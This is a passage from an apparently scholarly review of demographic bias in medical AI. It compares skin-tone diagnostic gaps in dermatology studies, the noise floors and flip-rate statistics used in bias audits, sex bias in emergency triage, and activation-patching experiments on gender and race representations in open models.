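A larger study with newer models found a larger gap. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave all 656 images to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and March 2026. A model scored 3 points for ranking the correct diagnosis first, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for leaving it out. On cancers, Gemini averaged 2.10 for types I–II and 0.65 for types V–VI, while ChatGPT averaged 1.37 and 0.69. Both differences were statistically significant.

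According to the published totals, Gemini omitted the correct diagnosis for 42 of the 97 cancers in the lightest and darkest skin groups combined. Given its average scores, it omitted the correct diagnosis for at most 14 of the 49 cancers on the lightest skin (29%), and therefore for at least 28 of the 48 on the darkest (58%). It may still have listed a different cancer in those cases, which could be enough to send the patient to a doctor.

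### Tests that found no gap

Frederickson and colleagues found no decline in GPT-5.2's diagnostic accuracy on darker skin. They merged the two darkest skin-tone classes in Milk10K, then took 92 lesions from each of the resulting five groups. The correct diagnosis was among the model's top three for 70% of lesions on the darkest skin and 66% on the lightest. With groups this size, a true gap of up to about 9 percentage points against the darkest group would still fit the data.

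The kind of error also differed between groups with similar accuracy. When GPT-5.2 classified lesions as malignant or benign from magnified images, it caught 79% of the malignant lesions in the darkest skin group and 83% in the next darkest, but only 38% to 48% in the three lighter groups. The researchers found no significant difference between groups in a combined measure of missed cancers and false alarms after correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, the model missed about half of the cancers on the lightest skin, which would matter to a dermatologist.

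*Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant* (2026) also found no diagnostic gap. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 87 images, 29 per skin-type group, and Claude correctly diagnosed about a quarter of the images in each group.

The table compares the results for the lightest and darkest groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals for the last three rows are calculated from the published counts.

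| Study | Model | Images or lesions in the study | Measure | Lightest group | Darkest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwat and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 656 | Mean score on cancers, 0 to 3 | 2.10 | 0.65 |
| Bhagwat and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.2 | 656 | Mean score on cancers, 0 to 3 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| Patel Housley and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 324 | Accuracy for melanoma | 71% (62–78) | 42% (30–54) |
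| Shah and Agarwal | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 102 | Correct diagnosis | 29% (17–46) | 18% (8–34) |
| Frederickson and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 460 | Correct diagnosis in top three | 66% (56–75) | 70% (60–79) |
| *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | Correct diagnosis listed | 24% (12–42) | 28% (15–46) |

The first four rows are not independent, because they all draw on the same image collection, DDI. If its images of dark skin are unusually hard, every study that uses them will find a gap.

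GPT-5.2 appears on both sides, so the choice of model cannot be the whole explanation. The images may explain the difference. Milk10K's lesions come with dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument with its own light. DDI consists of ordinary clinical photographs, which are closer to what a patient would upload from a phone.

### Different skin or different diseases

The two collections also contain different diseases, and so do the skin-type groups within DDI. Patel Housley and colleagues note that DDI has no images of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, on types V–VI. The cancers it shows on dark skin therefore differ from those on lighter skin, and may be rarer or harder to diagnose. A model could score lower on them even if skin tone itself did not affect its accuracy.

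The results for benign lesions support the same conclusion. ChatGPT 5.2 averaged 1.02 on benign lesions in skin types V–VI and 0.78 in types I–II, and the difference was not significant. If dark skin itself made photographs hard for the model to read, it should have done worse on benign lesions in dark skin too. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) examines this problem directly for image-reading models and, as its title suggests, gives more weight to the mix of diseases than to skin tone.

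That would change the scarcity view without refuting it. The data would lack examples of particular diseases, some of which are more common in dark-skinned patients, rather than examples of dark skin in general. Adding thousands of photographs of eczema on dark skin might then do little to improve detection of rare cancers.

### Photographs, red rashes and stated race

A model can get information about skin tone from a photograph, a written description of a rash, or a statement of the patient's race. Researchers have tested models far more thoroughly on photographs than on written descriptions of skin.

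A model that takes photographs as input uses an image encoder, which converts the picture into numbers that the language model can process with the text. In a written case, the writer has already looked at the skin and described the important features in words, so the encoder isn't used.

Suppose a model identifies the key features in 80% of photographs of light skin and 50% of photographs of dark skin. When it has those features, it diagnoses 90% of cases correctly regardless of skin tone, and when it lacks them, it is always wrong. Its accuracy on photographs is then 72% for light skin and 45% for dark skin. Written cases already describe the features, so its accuracy on them is 90% for both, and a text-only audit would find no accuracy gap.

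Real models seem to fail mainly at examining the skin. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 5,811 hospital cases. Given only photographs, GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis in its top three in 24.7% of cases. Dermatologists rated a sample of answers from the four open models. When the better of these models got the diagnosis wrong, their statements were still mostly factual, but they described the skin vaguely. The study did not compare results across skin tones, so it doesn't show whether models fail more often on dark skin.

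Describing a rash as red raises a different problem, because the word may be accurate for a light-skinned patient and wrong for a dark-skinned one with the same disease. If a counterfactual test changes "White" to "Black" but keeps "red rash", the result is a patient whom a doctor would seldom see. A better test would also change the colour to purple or dark brown and check whether the diagnosis stays the same. No published study appears to have done this with a language model. *Diagnostic Disparities in Erythema Visibility* reports that redness also fades less visibly under pressure on dark skin, so other common descriptions may need rewriting too.

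The last case is text that only states the patient's race. The evidence is mixed and mostly comes from general medicine. Omar and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between racial groups, and another in which the reading level of simplified radiology reports changed with the patient's race. In dermatology, the slightly feminine wording of GPT-4o mini's explanations does not indicate how the model interprets dark skin.

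Bhagwat and colleagues added the patient's skin type to the prompt to test whether this could make up for the models' weakness at reading images. The correct label did not significantly improve either model's diagnoses (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.40). When the label was as inaccurate as possible, such as type V–VI for a patient with very light skin, ChatGPT dropped the correct cancer from its diagnoses for ten images and added it for two. Gemini dropped it for six and added it for five. The study ran each prompt only once per image, so some of ChatGPT's changes may be random.

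Missing data can also affect treatment advice. In the 87-image study, Claude and Dermflow, a dermatology assistant that two of the researchers helped develop, wrote treatment plans after receiving the correct diagnosis and the patient's history. Two dermatologists rated the plans from 1 to 5. Claude's average rating was 4.35 for skin types I–II and 3.44 for types V–VI, and Dermflow's fell from 4.20 to 3.47. The drop came from inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis, for which the right treatment may depend on skin tone. For example, the risk that light therapy causes dark patches can vary with skin tone. The models' training data may have included too little about such differences, but the dermatologists may also have judged plans for dark skin more strictly.

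Some written answers leave out dark skin. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* found that no model took skin tone into account in its advice on skin cancer surgery. Only Claude mentioned melanoma under a nail. Every picture that ChatGPT and Gemini generated showed white skin. An audit that compared answers for Black and White patients could miss this omission because it would appear in both sets of answers.

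### Chest X-rays

Scarce data only partly explains the gap in radiology. Public collections of chest X-rays are far larger than DDI, and X-rays do not show skin colour. Yet *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports repeated findings that image-reading programs miss disease more often in some groups, with the gap larger for Black women in some tests. The programs' internal representations of the images also contain demographic information that nobody supplied. Scarcity may contribute, since some groups are still underrepresented, but the collections also contain wrong labels. If doctors had missed disease more often in one group and recorded those X-rays as normal, a program trained on a larger collection would still learn to repeat the mistake.

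### When more data does not close the gap

If scarcity causes the gap, balanced training data should remove it. Critics can cite *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, in which Aggarwal (2021) trained one image classifier on 150 pictures of light skin and another on 150 pictures of darker skin. Both classifiers had to distinguish melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, and the light-skin classifier did better on every measure.

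This is weak evidence because each classifier had only 30 test images. The reported rates correspond to 17 correct answers for light skin and 15 for darker skin, and guessing would also get 15 right on average. Aggarwal suggests that diseases may vary more in appearance on dark skin, so that a model would need more examples of dark skin than of light skin to do equally well. If so, a dataset with equal numbers of each would still have too few images of dark skin.

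Shah and Agarwal also tried adding data by building a custom version of ChatGPT with the other 554 DDI images, but it did no better than the original. They built it with ChatGPT's own tools and instructed it to learn from the images, which probably left the underlying model unchanged. A proper test would retrain the model itself.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) raises a more serious objection to this view. Adding example images to the prompt improved a small open model's detection of cancer on darker skin but made it worse on lighter skin. The researchers also found signs that the model treated blue or purple markings as evidence of cancer, which could include ink that a doctor drew around a suspicious lesion. A model that relies on ink needs examples of harmless lesions with marks too, and a larger collection without them would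 only strengthen that reliance.

Defenders of the scarcity view can point to models that improved with targeted training. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) started from SkinGPT-4, which was trained mostly on images of light skin and did worse on darker tones. After further training for particular diseases, the best version had demographic parity scores of 0.90 for skin types V and VI and 0.83 for types I and II. But demographic parity measures whether a model gives an answer equally often across groups, and a model can do that while being wrong more often for one group.

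*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that SkinGPT-R1 reached 41.4% accuracy for its worst-performing skin-type group on a public collection. On DDI, its lowest group accuracy was five times that of standard models. Its developers also changed the model's design to make it fairer, so the improvement shows that a gap can shrink, but not that missing images caused it.

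## The view that much of the difference is noise and study design

All the explanations so far depend on specialties really differing in how biased the models are, and a sceptic would say that nobody has shown this. On this view, a ranking of specialties mostly reflects small numbers of cases, random variation in the models' answers, and differences in how researchers measure bias. The models may still be biased, but the published results can't be used to tell which specialties are worse.

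### Answers that change when the case does not

A model can give two different answers to the same case. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in several steps, from triage to prescriptions and the written record. They ran each of sixteen invented vignettes ten times without changing a word, then compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. This gave 45 comparisons for each decision in each vignette, or 4,320 in all.

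The decision differed in 374 of those pairs, an instability floor of 8.7%. The floor varied greatly between decisions.

| Decision | Pairs of identical runs that disagreed |
|---|---|
| Move the patient to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Prescribe an opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer the patient | 7.5% |
| Rate the case as highly urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit the patient to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution with a controlled drug | 17.9% |

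The last figure may partly reflect a vague question, because the researchers gave the model no criteria for advising caution.

Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two extremes came from the two smallest models of known size, so a hospital could not have guessed a model's floor from its size. Turning off random word choice, by setting the temperature to 0, stopped three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer from disagreeing with themselves. But a model they reached through an online service still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of pairs at that setting.

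The exact order of the decisions in the table is uncertain because it is based on only sixteen vignettes. An earlier attempt with four vignettes gave a floor of 13.6% and a different order, and two of the six decisions never changed. A ranking of specialties could vary just as much with the choice of vignettes.

A flip rate is hard to interpret without a floor, the rate at which answers change when the same question is repeated. In the test by Purkayastha and colleagues, 20.3% of answers changed, which is within the range of floors for the six models, though the questions were different. They compared all six demographic versions of a question with the same single baseline answer, so one unusual baseline answer could make all six versions count as changed. Their records include ten runs of each question, which should be enough to estimate a floor.

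Tsintsiper and colleagues combined ten runs into each list of diagnoses before comparing men with women, which should have removed some of the noise. They don't describe comparing two lists for the same sex, which they could have done by splitting each set of ten runs into two sets of five.

### The formula for the floor

The floor follows from simple probability. Suppose a model refers a certain patient with probability p each time it sees the case.

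1. The chance that it refers the patient on one run and not on the next is p × (1 − p).
2. The chance of the same two answers in the opposite order is also p × (1 − p).
3. The chance that two identical runs disagree is therefore 2p(1 − p).

A model can treat men and women identically in two departments and still have different flip rates. If every case in the first department is a toss-up, p is 0.5 and the flip rate is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. If p is 0.05 for every case in the second, the flip rate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. Ranking the departments by flip rate would make the model look about five times as biased in the first, although it is not biased in either.

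Now suppose the model refers a man with probability m and a woman with the same symptoms with probability w. The two answers differ if the model refers only the man or only the woman, so the flip rate is m(1 − w) + w(1 − m). The floor is 2m(1 − m) for the man and 2w(1 − w) for the woman. Subtracting the average of the two floors from the flip rate leaves m² + w² − 2mw, which is (w − m)². In words:

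flip rate = average of the two floors + (difference in probability)²

Squaring makes a small difference tiny. A ten-point effect is 0.10, and its square is 0.01, or one percentage point.

| Chance of referral, man | Chance of referral, woman | Average floor | Added by the effect | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 0 points | 9.5% |
| 45% | 55% | 49.5% | 1 point | 50.5% |
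| 60% | 80% | 40% | 4 points | 44% |

The model in the third row has a ten-point bias, but its flip rate is almost the same as the unbiased model's in the first row. The model in the last row has a twenty-point bias, but its flip rate is lower than the unbiased model's and even below the 48% floor for men alone. Researchers therefore need to measure the floor for both groups, and a flip rate at or below the floor does not show that a model is fair.

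The formula applies to one case at a time. A department that refers half its patients could have a floor of zero if the model always referred the same half. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that all ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, so the other 21 accounted for the whole floor.

Fields with many borderline cases, as psychiatry may have, will have high flip rates even if the model treats every group alike. This gives sceptics a good answer to the view that judgement makes a specialty more biased.

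### Why the direction of the flips matters

Counting the flips in each direction separately reveals bias that the total hides. If a model refers men with probability 0.45 and women with probability 0.55, then in 1,000 cases it will refer only the woman in about 303 and only the man in about 203. Without bias, the two counts would be about equal. A difference of 100 is far more than chance would normally produce, although the total number of flips has hardly changed.

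The usual test for this is McNemar's test. It ignores the cases where the two answers agree and counts how many of the rest flip in each direction. If the split is much more uneven than fair coin tosses would produce, the model is treating the groups differently. The test works with a single run of each version, as long as there are enough separate cases.

Detecting even a ten-point effect takes many cases. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the test detected such an effect 0.4% of the time with 16 cases, 15% with 50, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. No specialty in the side-by-side comparisons is known to have had more than 26 cases.

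The test also misses effects that cancel out. When the simulated bias favoured one group in half the cases and the other group in the rest, the test detected it only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. Models referred homeless patients for mental health care more often in one set of studies and less often in another, so a hospital that pooled back pain cases with dizziness cases could miss a bias in this way.

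### Cases that do not represent their field

Some design problems would remain even if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. For example, the 44-specialty study represented most specialties with only one vignette each.

Letting a language model write the test cases can also affect measured bias. Models tend to write typical patients, so their cases may be clearer than real ones, giving bias less chance to affect the answer. The cases may also include details that suggest a patient's sex or race, and those details would remain in every version of the case. If one specialty's cases come from a model and another's from hospital notes, the difference in measured bias could come from how the cases were written.

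The evidence that model-written cases hide bias is weak. In their audit of pain decisions, Young and Matthews used 50 cases written by a clinician and six that Claude drafted and no clinician reviewed. They found no reliable racial or sex difference in either set, but six model-written cases are too few to test whether such cases hide bias. Models also wrote many of the cases in the tests with social labels, although Young and Matthews (2026) note in *EQUITRIAGE* that half the cases in the enlarged emergency study came from real patients.

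The details in a case can also hide a bias. In a pilot for the pain audit, the cases included the patient's own pain rating. The four models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers, so race and sex could have almost no effect on the ratings they gave. Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating before the main tests.

Even one name can create a false result. When names were the only clue to race and sex, Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. Most of that gap came from Greg Baker, one of the two names for White men, which had an average rating of 7.67. The other, Todd Walsh, averaged 7.77, and the names in the other groups averaged 7.73 to 7.83. A test that used only Greg Baker for White men could have led researchers to report a bias against them.

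### Many comparisons

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If they run one test in each of 44 specialties and no model is biased in any of them, they should still expect about two significant results. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁴, or about 90%, if the tests are independent. Testing several models, social groups and decisions in each specialty multiplies the expected number of false positives.

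Researchers can correct for chance findings by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. In the pain audit, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations and made 1,386 comparisons between White men and other patients. Before correction, 25 comparisons were significant, though chance alone could have produced as many as 69. None remained significant after correction across the whole study. Changing the patient's identity flipped the answer more often than rerunning the same case did, but only by a median of 0.5 percentage points.

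When the researchers corrected within each model instead, six differences remained significant. All six favoured Black patients: the models either rated their pain up to 0.17 points higher on a scale of 0 to 10 or offered them an opioid about 10 percentage points more often. These may be small real effects that the stricter correction removed. The study also put much tighter bounds on differences in pain ratings than on differences in opioid decisions, so finding no reliable difference is less reassuring for opioids.

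Several results in the same direction can also look more convincing than they are. In the tests with names, Mistral's Ministral 3 recommended strong opioids less often for all seven other groups than for White men. If the seven comparisons were independent, they would all point the same way by chance only one time in 64. But they all used the same answers about White men, so a few unusually high ones would have made every other group look low.

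### Different measures and settings

Studies of different specialties also rarely use the same measure, and a model can look biased on one measure and fair on another. Young and Matthews gave DeepSeek-V3.1 male and female versions of thousands of emergency cases. When the two versions received different urgency levels, the model rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. But among patients it placed at the same level, hospital admission rates for men and women differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

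Different measures sometimes agree, though. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating applications one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. Five models rated each case, made a yes-or-no decision about it and ranked it against others.

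The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. The first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference measured. These results weaken the claim that measures explain the conflicting results between specialties, but each field had only 12 basic cases, and the study could have missed small effects in triage.

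Vohra and Ravikiran also found a false effect in their own data. In a hiring test with reworded instructions, the model seemed to rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower. However, the Black and White names were attached to different applications, and those with Black names had received lower ratings before the rewording. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Comparisons between specialties always carry this risk, because a heart patient and a psychiatric patient cannot have the same case. Researchers can only try to match the specialties on something relevant, such as how often doctors agree on the answer.

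Technical settings also affect results. In the pain audit, Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher opioid dose for White men in 6% of answers when it ran on the researchers' computer and in 31% when it ran through an online service. The two setups differed in software, numerical precision and prompt format. Two papers that name the same model may therefore have tested systems that behave quite differently.

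### A significant result in one field but not another

Finding a significant gap between men and women in cardiology but not in psychiatry does not test whether a model is more biased in cardiology. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* gives an example with a significance threshold of 0.01. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If it is 0.009 in one group and 0.011 in another, only the first result is significant, although the evidence is almost equally strong in both.

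An interaction test compares the demographic gaps in different specialties. In an invented example, a model assesses 200 men and 200 women in each specialty, and the researcher records how often it recommends further tests.

| Field | Men | Women | Gap | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.3 to 19.7 | 0.04 |
| Psychiatry | 50% | 42% | 8 points | −1.7 to 17.7 | 0.11 |
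| Difference between the gaps | | | 2 points | −11.7 to 15.7 | 0.78 |

Only the cardiology gap is significant, but the last row provides no evidence that the fields differ. The psychiatry result does not show that the model is fair there either, because its interval includes gaps of up to 17.7 points. *Interaction effect* makes the same point, that a lack of evidence for a difference does not show that there is none.

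Researchers can run the test by fitting this equation:

chance of a recommendation = a + b × woman + c × psychiatry + d × woman × psychiatry

Each word equals 1 if it applies to the patient and 0 if not. In the example, a is 50%, b is −10 points, c is 0 and d is +2 points. The interaction, d, is how much the gap between women and men changes from cardiology to psychiatry.

Researchers should also decide in advance whether to measure gaps in percentage points or odds ratios, because if two specialties have different baseline rates, their gaps can be equal on one scale and unequal on the other.

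An interaction test, which checks whether the gap between men and women differs between fields, needs far more cases than a test for a gap within one field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap in cardiology, the researcher would need about 390 men and 390 women. Detecting a ten-point difference between the cardiology and psychiatry gaps with the same probability would take about 770 men and 770 women in each field, or roughly 3,100 patients. Using male and female versions of the same cases would lower these numbers.

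Biologists often skip this test. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that when researchers asked whether males and females respond differently to a treatment, they tested the interaction only 29% of the time. In most other cases, they just checked whether the result was significant in each sex.

### What random flips cannot explain

Random noise should make a model rate women as less urgent than men about as often as the reverse. If a model rates women as less urgent across hundreds of separate cases, noise is a poor explanation, especially if other models do the same.

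Young and Matthews provide the best test of this reply in their triage study. They took 9,346 cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, added invented first names, and made a male and a female version of each. Five models assigned every version to one of five urgency levels. They also ran the cases without the patient's name, age and sex. The two versions of a case should then have been identical, so the share of pairs that still received different urgency levels gives a rough floor for the noise.

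| Model | Flip rate, male and female versions | Flip rate, details removed | Women rated less urgent for each man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |

Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but its flips were almost balanced between men and women. The researchers had decided in advance that a flip rate above 5% would indicate more than noise. Three of the models exceeded 5% even with the details removed, so each model's noise floor needs to be measured instead of relying on a fixed threshold.

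DeepSeek's results fit the formula. Its flip rate was almost the same with and without the patient's details, so the total alone would not have revealed a bias. But when the versions differed in sex, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44). With the details removed, the ratio was 1.00. The imbalance was about 4 percentage points of all cases, and a 4-point effect spread evenly across them would add only about 0.2 points to the flip rate.

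Replacing a name with another from the same sex and racial group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, also changed DeepSeek's answer in 9.9% of cases. These changes were split almost evenly between the two directions, at 1.02 to 1. Gemini's answers changed in 18.5% of cases after the same kind of swap, but the cases with swapped names ran on a different service from the originals, which may have caused some of the changes.

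The study also found that the gap between women and men varied by medical complaint, which noise does not easily explain. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 cases and the man in 10, a ratio of 9.1 to 1. For psychiatric complaints, the ratio was 1.45 to 1. Gemini showed the same pattern, with ratios of 4.83 to 1 for chest pain and 1.20 to 1 for psychiatric complaints. Before the study, the researchers predicted that these two complaints would show the largest gaps, so they did not pick out chest pain after seeing the results.

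The published figures allow a rough test of whether DeepSeek's bias differed between chest pain and psychiatric complaints. The psychiatric ratio of 1.45 to 1 requires at least 27 flips, 16 in one direction and 11 in the other. Even with only 27, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 tests. DeepSeek was therefore more biased in triage for chest pain than for psychiatric complaints, the opposite of what one would expect from psychiatry's reputation. This result applies to emergency department triage and does not show how the model would treat patients in a psychiatric clinic.

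Agreement between models does not rule out a flaw in the cases, because every model was tested on the same ones. Checking for such a flaw requires a different set of cases. Young and Matthews cite a study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which a model gave otherwise identical cases a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman. The effect was much smaller than in the shared cases, but it was in the same direction, with different patients in another country.

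### Which findings survive

The findings below are too large or too consistent for random flips to be a likely explanation.

| Finding | Why noise is an unlikely cause | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Gemini rate women with chest pain as less urgent | The flips are very uneven and come from real patients' records | Three other models had no clear overall lean against women |
| GPT-4 makes too many invented heart patients male | It wrote 1,000 cases per condition and leaned towards men in 14 of 15 | This does not show that it recommends different care |
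| GPT-4 adjusts kidney estimates for race | Its adjustment across 20,000 simulated patients nearly matches a withdrawn equation | Newer models may not do this |
| Social labels affect mental health advice more than other emergency advice | All nine models had their largest gap on that question | The direction reversed in patients with dizziness |
| Race affects the choice between anorexia and depression in ambiguous cases | The effect of being Black rather than White had the same direction in all ten models | The clinical text may have differed between groups |

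Repeated runs give the emergency result some further support. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that Omar and colleagues ran 100 of their vignettes five times on nine models and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Individual answers may still have flipped, since flips in opposite directions leave the overall rates much the same.

Most of the finer comparisons between specialties are not well supported. The "female" and "male" labels in the 44-specialty study, Llama's judgements about whether gender was relevant, and the worrying treatment advice in the ten psychiatric cases are all based on too few cases or runs. No study has asked the same questions about enough cases in enough specialties to rank them by bias.

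## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

Most studies of specialty bias observe what a model does without changing the model or its training, so several explanations can usually account for the same observation. A model that describes heart patients as men might have learned to do so from cardiology's teaching cases, from the real majority of men among heart attack patients, or from the general bias towards men in English text. To choose between these explanations, researchers need experiments in which the explanations predict different results.

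### Where the predictions differ

| What the researcher changes | Written record | Disease frequency | Kind of question | Missing data | Noise and study design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field, with the same question | Bias follows the patients the field writes about | Bias follows the patients who get the disease | Bias stays about the same size | Accuracy falls where examples are scarce | No difference beyond chance |
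| The question, within one field | The same group is favoured each time | Gaps appear only where frequency is relevant | Bias changes a lot | Errors appear wherever the missing knowledge matters | Gaps follow answer options and starting rates |
| The amount of clinical detail | Bias shrinks | Bias shrinks | Bias shrinks | Gap shrinks if the detail supplies what the model failed to recognise | Random flips become rarer |
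| The training text | Bias follows the new text | No change if both texts describe real patients accurately | Open judgements remain the worst | Gap shrinks as examples are added | Changes are no larger than after retraining on the same text |
| A stated probability instead of a label | The probability is skewed too | The probability is close to the real figure | Gaps remain mainly in unclear cases | The probability is less accurate for the scarce group | Most differences disappear |

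Adding clinical detail does little to separate the explanations, because nearly all of them predict that it will shrink the gaps between demographic groups. A stereotype and a real difference in disease frequency, for example, both matter less once test results settle the diagnosis. The smaller gaps in the clearer dizziness cases therefore fit almost any explanation. Asking the model for a probability mainly tests the disease-frequency explanation, since a forced label hides how strongly the model favors its answer. Changing the training text is the most informative experiment, but also the most expensive.

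### Changing values inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's internal computations while it runs. Ahsan and colleagues did this by using activation patching on OLMo, the small open model that wrote nearly all of its sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis cases about women. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. Patching copies some of these numbers from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

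1. The researchers gave OLMo the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for "Male" at one layer.
2. They asked OLMo for a case of a particular disease.
3. While OLMo processed the request, they replaced the activations for one piece of the text with the saved ones, at the same layer.
4. They measured how much more probable the word "Male" became as the patient's gender.
5. They repeated this at other layers and positions to find where the replacement had the largest effect.

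They scored each replacement as (p* − p) / (1 − p), where p is OLMo's probability of writing "Male" before patching and p* is the probability after it. If patching raised the probability from 2% to 51%, the score would be 0.49 / 0.98, or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that patching had raised it to 100%.

The effect, averaged over six diseases, was strongest at layer 18, a middle layer, and at the last piece of the disease's name. The researchers generated 1,000 cases per disease with the patch in place. Copying the male activations unchanged did not switch the patient's gender, but doubling them made every sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis patient male. Activations taken from "preeclampsia" had the opposite effect, raising the share of women in OLMo's colon cancer cases from 8% to 96% without any scaling.

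Race was harder to change than gender. Replacing activations had an effect at layer 4 and again at layers 18 to 20, but no single layer affected race as much as layer 18 affected gender. Replacing activations in a block of neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that OLMo's information about race is more spread out across layers.

The researchers tested whether these activations affect a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed the patient's sex, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. OLMo output "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often with female activations than with male ones, and 8.25 points more often with Black activations than with White ones. The results varied with the wording of the question, by about 2.2 points for gender and 5.8 for race. When the researchers instead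 stated the patient's race in the prompt, the gap between Black and White patients was only 4.3 points.

In a diagnosis test, patching moved the correct answer by an average of 0.24 places between men and women and 0.08 places between Black and White patients. Each figure comes from a single case, and a doctor would hardly notice differences that small.

Activation patching gives better evidence of cause than comparing outputs, because the researchers changed only activations inside the model and the patient's gender in the output changed as a result. But it doesn't show how the model came to associate disease names with a gender. Teaching cases, real disease frequencies and later training could all produce the same activations.

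Ahsan and colleagues examined only a handful of diseases in one model, so their results provide little evidence about differences between specialties. Activations taken from "prostate" changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nurse and secretary, so OLMo seems to use much the same representation of gender inside and outside medicine. Specialties could still differ in how strongly their disease names activate that representation. Researchers could test this by measuring the effect for fifty heart conditions and fifty psychiatric ones.

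### Race cues in three open models

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for representations of race and ethnicity in three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). They used sentences from real hospital notes that stated the patient's race or hinted at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. They then searched each model's last four layers for neurons, the individual units in a layer, whose output pointed towards words for a particular group.

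The study found many such neurons, associated with countries, languages and surnames as well as racial labels. Some of Qwen's neurons for Black patients were linked to words such as "segregation" and "slavery". The patterns differed between the models, so locating these neurons in one model would not show where to intervene in another.

To test whether the neurons affected answers, Hu and colleagues asked the models to guess a patient's race from the indirect hints. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. They then reversed and amplified the neurons linked to the wrong answer. This corrected about 80% of Llama's most common type of error, 75% of Mistral's and all of Qwen's, although Mistral had made only 16 such errors and Qwen 27. Stronger interventions damaged the output, and at the highest setting 63% of Qwen's answers no longer named any of the groups.

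These correction rates may look more impressive than they are. The models had only three answers to choose from, so blocking "Asian" left only the right answer and one wrong answer. The test also involved guessing race, which no clinic should want a model to do. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment, and they did not compare specialties.

### Retraining on balanced cases

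Only one of these experiments reports results by specialty. Benkirane and colleagues retrained GPT-4o mini on JAMA cases with a balanced mix of genders and ethnic groups, then scored the wording of its explanations again. The training cases dated from 2020 or earlier and the test cases from after 2022.

| Field | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic test interpretation | 0.88 | −1.83 | −2.71 |
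| Psychiatry | 0.97 | −0.56 | −1.53 |
| Ophthalmology | 1.38 | 0.33 | −1.05 |
| General medicine | 0.49 | −0.28 | −0.77 |
| Cardiology | −1.24 | −1.94 | −0.70 |
| Dermatology | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| Neurosurgery | −0.76 | −0.87 | −0.11 |

The scores of all seven fields moved in the masculine direction. Dermatology looks like a success because it started slightly on the feminine side and happened to stop near zero. Cardiology was already masculine and moved further from zero, so it looks like a failure. The average distance from zero fell only from 0.89 to 0.83.

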